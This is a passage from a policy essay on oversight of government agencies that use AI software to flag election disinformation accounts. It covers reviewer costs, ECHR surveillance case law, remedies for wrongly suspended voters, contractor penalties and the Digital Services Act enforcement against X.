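At 15 minutes per account, the first reviewers need 75 hours. They clear 179 voters and approve the 120 foreign-run accounts for referral, but they also wrongly approve the nurse's. Second reviewers then spend 37.5 hours examining those 121 accounts, mixed with 29 cleared accounts so that they can't guess the earlier verdict. The nurse's second reviewer finds eight years of posts about her ward and a local news report with her photograph. The reviewer refuses to approve the referral, so the agency can't refer the nurse.

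Suppose the second reviewer also makes a mistake because the nurse has hidden her older posts. The agency refers 121 accounts and the platform suspends them all. The agency must then tell the nurse what it did. She objects and sends proof of her identity, and a new reviewer clears her within 48 hours. The agency withdraws the referral, but it can't order the platform to restore her account, so she may also have to complain to the platform. The draft hasn't prevented the harm, but she learns who caused it and has a quick way to contest it.

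If the log shows that reviewers mistook scheduled posts for central control, the agency can also recheck everyone it referred for that reason, including people who never objected.

Naming a foreign government would take longer. The independent approver might accept that the accounts are fake and foreign-run but find the evidence too weak to identify the government behind them. In that case, the agency could still publish a correction and describe the network without naming a government.

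The draft doesn't cover every kind of covert influence. If a real influencer secretly took foreign money to spread the rumour, the agency probably couldn't refer his account, because he runs it openly under his own name. Campaign finance or advertising law would be a better way to deal with the payment.

### Cost, delay and legitimacy

Reviewing this network takes 112.5 hours. At an assumed €50 an hour, that costs about €5,600, not counting testers, appeals or the independent approver. VIGINUM detected 259 inauthentic phenomena in 2024. If each had needed as much review, the work would have taken about 29,000 hours, or a year's work for 19 full-time staff in an agency of 56. That is probably an overestimate, because many cases never lead to a referral. Review is still a serious expense, and a small election regulator might need to share reviewers with other bodies.

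Ten reviewers who each spent six hours a day on cases would finish in just under two days. That is acceptable five weeks before an election but too slow the night before. The agency could refer approved accounts in batches, starting on the first day. Warnings and corrections need only one reviewer. The Act could also let software refer exact copies of a post, including the caption, once two reviewers have confirmed that the post is a forgery.

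Some campaigns would still escape, because a new network that appeared on the last evening might finish its campaign before anyone could refer it. Platforms could suspend the accounts under their own rules, and officials could publish a correction. Even so, under this draft some fake accounts will survive so that fewer real voters lose their accounts.

The risk of legitimising state monitoring is harder to deal with. A law full of safeguards could make a surveillance programme look respectable, and members of parliament might stop asking whether the country needs it. Green similarly warns that oversight rules can protect bad software from criticism. Clause 1 helps by giving agencies no new powers, and clause 11 requires Parliament to reconsider the software every two years. But renewals can become routine, especially if ministers describe each one as essential to national security.

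Governments can also argue that they have a duty to act. Abbas and colleagues report that in *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights considered what states must do to protect elections from serious foreign interference. The court found that Britain had done enough, citing parliamentary inquiries, specialist government units and new laws. The judgment supports acting against interference, but it doesn't establish that a state must use AI to monitor what people post.

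Several governments already monitor online campaigns, with or without such a duty. The draft would probably restrain that work more than encourage it in countries with independent courts and an independent press. Elsewhere, an agency could complete all the required paperwork and still target the opposition. Abbas and colleagues found that less free countries tend to give their authorities somewhat stronger powers over online content, although the correlation is modest (−0.35). Where the government controls the reviewers, the independent approver and the judges, it would be safer not to allow the software at all.

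## Who can enforce the duty when the work is partly secret?

The best enforcer would be an independent commissioner who can inspect secret files and give binding orders, backed by a tribunal that hears complaints from anyone who suspects an agency has flagged them. Britain has both for interception and other covert surveillance, but neither clearly covers officials who read public posts and contact platforms about them by email.

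### Suing over a hidden flag

Suppose an agency refers the voter who joked about the hospital rumour to the platform, and the platform suspends her account. The platform tells her only that she broke its rules on fake accounts. If she asks the agency whether it was involved, it may refuse to confirm or deny it. If she correctly guesses that it was and sues, the platform can say it applied its own rules, and the agency can say its evidence is classified.

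In the United States, a judge might never examine the evidence, because a federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. She must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. She can prove the injury, but the agency holds the file that would prove the cause. Most of the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* failed to show causation even though they had obtained many official emails.

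Secrecy makes standing even harder to establish. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law on the surveillance of foreigners abroad because they often spoke to people the government was likely to watch. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing because they couldn't show that the government was about to intercept their conversations, which only the government could have known.

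In its 2021 judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state need not tell people about surveillance if anyone who suspects it can go to court. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal works this way and can read secret files. But when a claim fails, the tribunal normally says only that it has made no decision in the claimant's favour, so she doesn't learn whether officials watched her lawfully or didn't watch her at all.

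Ordinary British courts can also consider secret evidence in civil cases. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the claimant in the closed hearing but normally can't discuss the evidence with her. This could seriously handicap the voter. If analysts suspected her because she posts at the same times each day, she could explain that she posts on her commute, but only if someone told her why they suspected her.

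Even experienced litigants depend on what the government discloses. The campaign group Liberty challenged Britain's surveillance laws in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Liberty v SSHD & SSFCA* (2019). It could argue that the security service MI5 had mishandled data only because the government revealed the problem during the case. MI5 had reported the problem to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner earlier that year, long after it began. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully.

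### Comparing the enforcers

| Enforcer | Access to evidence | Independence | Binding power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and tribunals | Good, but only once someone brings a case | High | Yes |
| Data protection authorities | Can demand files, subject to national security exemptions | Usually high | Can order deletion or stop the use of data; powers to fine public bodies vary |
| Parliamentary committees | Mostly public evidence; intelligence committees see some secrets | Mixed, since members belong to parties | No |
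| Public auditors | Good access to records and spending | High | Usually none |
| Ethics committees | Can be excellent | Weak if they sit inside the agency's hierarchy | Usually none |
| Independent commissioners | Can inspect secret files without waiting for a complaint | High if they have fixed terms and their own staff | Depends on the statute |

VIGINUM's ethics committee has better access to the secret work than most judges would get, but it cannot issue binding orders as a court can. A commissioner could have both that access and the power to issue binding orders.

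Data protection authorities come close to this, but they mainly examine how an agency uses personal data. They could find that it kept a voter's posts too long, but might struggle to decide whether it had investigated the opposition more than the government. They can also be slow. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026) describes a case that began in 2018, when a man complained that Facebook hadn't given him access to his data. Eight years later, the Irish authority had reached only a preliminary draft decision, which proposed fines of up to €430 million.

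Auditors are better at finding faults that affect many people. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six failed to meet basic requirements. An audit of a disinformation detector could reveal high error rates for a minority language even if nobody had complained, but it wouldn't restore an individual voter's account.

Independent oversight matters because the people who run counter-disinformation bodies may hold strong political views. Poland has just launched a national centre to counter disinformation, headed by Paweł Olszewski, a former deputy minister. According to EU DisinfoLab, Olszewski has named the far-right politician Grzegorz Braun as a threat to state security. Olszewski may have good grounds, but if the centre flagged Braun's supporters, somebody outside it should check the evidence.

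### Could Britain's existing overseers do the job?

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a serving or former senior judge. The Commissioner and a team of Judicial Commissioners approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect. Inspectors then check how intelligence agencies, police forces and other public bodies use their covert powers.

The Commissioner could currently supervise only part of the work against disinformation. Inspectors could examine an authorisation to follow one person's posts covertly, but a broad search of public posts or an email to a platform probably involves no power that the Commissioner oversees. Similarly, the tribunal hears human rights claims against the intelligence agencies, but a claim about a civilian department's email would usually go to an ordinary court.

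Oversight would therefore depend heavily on where the planned National Centre for Information Defence was located. Intelligence agencies need authorisation to keep large datasets about people who are mostly of no interest to them. In the *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, Anderson (2023) endorsed lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, and Parliament adopted such rules in 2024. A collection of public posts might qualify. A Judicial Commissioner would normally have to approve either the dataset or the category it belonged to.

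A team in the Cabinet Office could collect the same posts without that approval. Under *Part 6 Bulk warrants* of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, only the heads of intelligence services and people acting for them can apply for a bulk interception warrant, but the team wouldn't need one to read public posts. Putting the centre inside GCHQ would therefore mean less public disclosure but more independent supervision of its data.

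Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has a similar limit. In UK Parliament's *National Cyber Security Centre* (2026), a minister confirmed that the committee scrutinises the cyber centre, which is part of GCHQ. It would also cover the new centre if ministers put it there. If they put it elsewhere, the committee could oversee it only if it sat in one of the few Cabinet Office units the committee already oversees, or if the prime minister agreed to a wider remit. The committee can see secret material, but it can't reverse a referral, ministers can withhold some of the material, and the prime minister can keep sensitive passages out of its reports.

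An ordinary select committee can question ministers in public but rarely sees secret files. The Foreign Affairs Committee also has a stake in the centre's success, because it proposed one. It had asked for a statute and parliamentary oversight as well, and the prime minister has promised neither. Even so, the committee's chair, Emily Thornberry, said in UK Parliament's *Foreign Affairs Committee welcomes new centre to combat disinformation* (2026) that it had "recommended exactly this".

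### What "end-to-end safeguards" means

*Big Brother Watch* began after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed large surveillance programmes in 2013. Journalists and human rights groups challenged Britain's bulk interception, in which agencies collected huge volumes of communications from cables and then searched them. The applicants thought their messages had probably been intercepted.

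The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may run such a system. But it required "end-to-end safeguards", meaning checks at every stage:

- officials must assess whether each step is necessary and proportionate;
- a body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the start;
- an independent authority must supervise it while it runs;
- an independent body must be able to review it afterwards.

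Britain's system under a law from 2000 had three defects. A minister approved the warrants, applications didn't list the categories of search terms, and analysts could use search terms linked to an identifiable person without prior approval. The Court unanimously found that the system violated the right to privacy. It also found a violation of free expression over journalists' material.

The third defect is especially relevant to human review. Analysts had to justify each new search term by choosing a reason from a drop-down menu and explaining in their own words why the search was necessary and proportionate. An independent commissioner later checked these explanations and praised their quality, but the Court wanted a second person to check the justification before the search took place. So when an agency searches for a particular person, it can't assume that one analyst's well-written reasons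 and an inspection months later will satisfy the Court.

The European Court of Human Rights assesses a surveillance system as a whole, so strong safeguards in one place can partly make up for weak ones elsewhere. A government therefore can't be sure in advance which combination of safeguards will be enough. A separate opinion published with the judgment objected that the Court's list of criteria didn't by itself set minimum requirements.

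The ruling doesn't directly judge current British law. The 2016 Act had already replaced the 2000 rules and introduced approval by Judicial Commissioners.

### From private messages to public posts

The Court might not require a disinformation agency to adopt every safeguard that applies to interception, because public posts are less private than intercepted messages, but *Catt* suggests it would require some. The table shows which parts of the 2021 ruling would be useful for public posts and which would not.

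| Interception safeguard | Should it apply to public posts? |
|---|---|
| Independent approval at the outset | Yes for long or politically sensitive searches, though the Court may not require it |
| Approval of categories of search terms | Yes, because they determine whose posts analysts see |
| A second person's approval before searching for an individual | Yes |
| Independent supervision and records at every stage | Yes, including contact with platforms |
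| Rules on which cables to tap | No, because the agency taps none |
| Limits based on whether a message crosses a border | No, because a public post has no fixed recipient |
| A remedy that works without telling the person | Only as a backup, because the agency can usually tell her |

The European Court of Human Rights' reasons for not requiring notice of bulk interception fit social media poorly. The Court observed that bulk interception mostly targets people abroad, whom the authorities may be unable to locate. But an agency that refers an account to a platform can send a notice through the platform without knowing where the account's owner lives.

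If a state doesn't notify people that it has intercepted their communications, the Court requires a complaints body that is independent of the government, follows a fair procedure and gives reasoned decisions. The body must also be able to order officials to stop unlawful interception and destroy the material. An ethics committee that only makes recommendations would not meet these requirements.

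Sharing information needs its own check. The European Court of Human Rights applied the same test in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, decided on the same day, and found a violation, partly because Swedish law didn't require officials to consider people's privacy before passing intercepted material to foreign partners. A disinformation agency creates a similar risk when it gives a list of accounts to a platform or a foreign government, because it can't control how the recipient uses it.

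Neither judgment settles what should happen when a referral leads to a suspension. Unlike interception, a suspension stops people from speaking, so the agency would still have to satisfy the three-part test for restricting expression even if every search had the right approval.

### Remedies for a wrong flag

During a campaign, the voter mainly needs a quick correction. An overseer with binding powers could order the agency to withdraw its referral, but would need separate legal authority to make the platform restore her account.

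The agency shouldn't delete her posts from its files before she has had a chance to complain, because it could destroy the evidence of its own error. The coded log in the draft duty is one way to keep a record of the decision without keeping a file on her.

Notifying people afterwards would help those who never suspected anything. Another separate opinion in the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch* judgment proposed telling people once interception had ended, unless this would endanger national security. Where it would, a judge could examine the whole operation while a privacy lawyer represented the person. The majority didn't require this, but it would be a good model for cases where an agency wants to delay notice.

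Compensation is often slow and hard to obtain. The *Big Brother Watch* claimants filed their cases between 2013 and 2015 and waited until 2021 for the final judgment. According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021), they asked for no damages, and the Court awarded some of them €91,000 in costs. The voter would also struggle to put a price on two weeks of lost political speech. A law could instead set a fixed payment, such as €100 for each day of wrongful suspension. If an agency's mistake silenced 180 voters for six days, the agency would owe €108,000, which would give it a reason to correct the list quickly.

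The proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped people sue. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025, and it has no successor, as Bauer notes. Its withdrawal matters less here because most disinformation detectors probably aren't high-risk. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, makes some defects easier to prove. But it covers injury, property damage and lost data, so a damaged reputation wouldn't qualify by itself.

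If the same mistake keeps happening, an overseer should be able to suspend the system, but turning off all detection a week before a vote would be risky. A better order would stop the agency from making referrals based on the software but let analysts keep looking for campaigns.

Fines work less well against a public agency than against a company. The money goes from one part of the state to another, and the agency might cover the fine by employing fewer reviewers. The GDPR lets each country decide whether its regulator can fine public bodies, and French law exempts the state. Losing permission to use the software would be harder for an agency to absorb than a fine.

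### Contract penalties and human oversight

An agency that buys its detector and some of its review from a contractor can't easily tell whether the contractor keeps skilled people who could step in when the software fails. Bauer models one solution for expert services in general, in which the contractor promises to pay a large sum if the work fails and the client can prove it. A contractor without capable staff would find that promise too risky.

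Let *v* be the value of the contract, *L* the promised payment and *θ* the chance that the client can prove a failure. The promise works only if it meets three conditions:

- *L* is at least *v/θ*, to make up for the failures the client can't prove;
- *L* is no more than the contractor can pay;
- *L* is no more than *m* times *v*, where *m* is the largest multiple of the loss that a court will enforce.

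Suppose the contract is worth €100,000 and the client could normally prove 85% of failures. If the contractor checks its software with a tool based on the same AI model, the software and the tool may make the same mistakes. If this reduces the chance of proof by a fifth, to 68%, the promised payment must be at least about €147,000. If a court will enforce only €100,000, the client can't use the promise to tell good contractors from bad ones.

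Since 2015, English courts have been able to enforce a payment above the actual loss if it protects a legitimate interest and isn't out of all proportion to that interest. Bauer assumes that courts could accept human fallback as such an interest, but only where the payment people expect courts to enforce is large enough to work. This makes the rule circular, because what courts enforce depends on whether such promises work, which in turn depends on what people expect courts to enforce.

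For England, he represents this as next *m* = 1 + 3*F*(*m*), where *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a multiple of *m* is enough. If people expect a multiple of 1, it is enough in no case and the multiple stays at 1, while if they expect 4, it is enough in every case and the multiple stays at 4. The tipping point between them is 1.77, at which about 26% of cases qualify. Expectations above that point rise towards 4, and those below it fall to 1.

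In the model, a temporary insurance problem could cause lasting damage. If contractors could pay only 1.5 times the contract's value, expectations would fall below the tipping point in the third period and keep falling to 1 even after insurers restored cover. If the shock lasted only one period, expectations would recover.

Bauer checked the model's core logic in the proof language Lean, so the weak points are the assumptions. No court is known to have recognised human fallback as a legitimate interest, and one ruling against it would invalidate the model for that country. Bauer set the English figures from legal sources and earlier work instead of estimating them from a large sample of contracts. Contractors may also be able to avoid the penalty rule by writing the payment as a price adjustment, which would limit the harm to the cost of redrafting. Bauer runs a compliance firm, so he has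 a commercial interest in the subject.

A legislature can't use the model to decide how much to fine an agency. Parliament can set a fine by statute without relying on contract law, and the voter isn't a party to the contract. The model is most useful for showing that better evidence can reduce the payment needed. If better logs raised the chance of proving a failure from 68% to 90%, the promised payment could fall from €147,000 to about €111,000 and be equally effective.

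### Enforcement against X

The Digital Services Act allows much larger penalties against platforms. EU DisinfoLab reports that the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. The fine concerned X's misleading blue checkmark design, its advertising database and researchers' access to public data. The Commission did not fine X for hosting disinformation, wrongly removing lawful posts or using too few human reviewers. The breach over researchers' access still matters for oversight, because outsiders need data to check a platform's decisions.

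Irish cases deal more directly with complaints. Users complained to the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, about X's own complaint system. The regulator passed information from these complaints to its supervisory team for a possible investigation, and X asked the High Court to quash that decision. In March 2026 the court refused to stop the regulator from using the information while the case was pending. Judge Cian Ferriter said X had understated the public interest in an orderly complaints process, according to The Irish Times' *X refused stay in Coimisiún na Meán challenge* (2026). In October X lost its challenge to the regulator's handling of complaints, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk's 'X' loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026).

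Elon Musk and the parent company X Holdings brought a separate case to stop an investigation under Article 20, arguing that only X's Irish subsidiary provides the service in the EU. The High Court let the investigation proceed in November. Musk and X Holdings can raise the same issues afterwards if the regulator rules against them, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*. The Irish Times' *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has ‘decisive influence’ over X* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a breach at 6% of turnover.

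The investigation might not help the voter much. The regulator is examining whether people can appeal when X refuses to remove a post they reported, according to Echo Live's *Elon Musk and X granted High Court permission*, whereas her complaint is that a platform removed too much. But the regulator is also examining whether the complaint system is easy to find and use, which would matter to her too.

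Some parties can use the courts more easily than others. *Elon Musk's X brings another five judicial review actions* (Brennan, 2026) reports that X began five more cases against the regulator in July. X receives formal notice of an investigation and can challenge it before the regulator reaches a conclusion, whereas a voter may never learn that an agency made a decision about her.

### What an agency can safely publish

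An agency can disclose a lot about its mistakes without revealing its methods. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner already publishes annual figures on the use of covert powers and on serious errors. A counter-disinformation agency could publish similar totals.

| Figure | Why it is useful |
|---|---|
| Flags, and the share that reviewers reject | Shows whether the software overwhelms reviewers |
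| Referrals, and the share that each platform accepts | Suggests whether platforms make their own decisions |
| People notified, objections and reversals | Shows whether the complaint process works |
| Errors in random checks, by language | Finds mistakes that nobody complained about |
| Delayed notices and the average delay | Reveals whether secrecy has become routine |

Reversals and errors need to be counted separately because the reversal rate can understate the error rate. Suppose an agency refers 2,000 accounts in a year and withdraws 20 referrals after objections, a reversal rate of 1%. If outside testers recheck 200 randomly chosen referrals and find ten mistakes, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 9%, so the agency may have wrongly referred 60 to 180 people. The testers would need access to secret evidence, but they could publish the result without revealing that evidence.

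The agency should keep its exact search terms, detection thresholds and confidential sources secret, because the people running a disinformation campaign could use them to avoid detection. It should also withhold the names of people it has cleared. The general subjects it monitors are less sensitive, and voters need to know them to judge whether the agency is investigating foreign deception or domestic criticism.

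Publishing small counts can reveal an investigation to its targets. If an agency reported 300 flags in a language that few campaigns use, the operators of a network of 300 accounts might realise that analysts had found every account. The agency could combine the figures for several languages or delay publication until the investigation ends. The commissioner should see the full figures immediately, so that a delay in publication doesn't also delay the discovery of a serious error.
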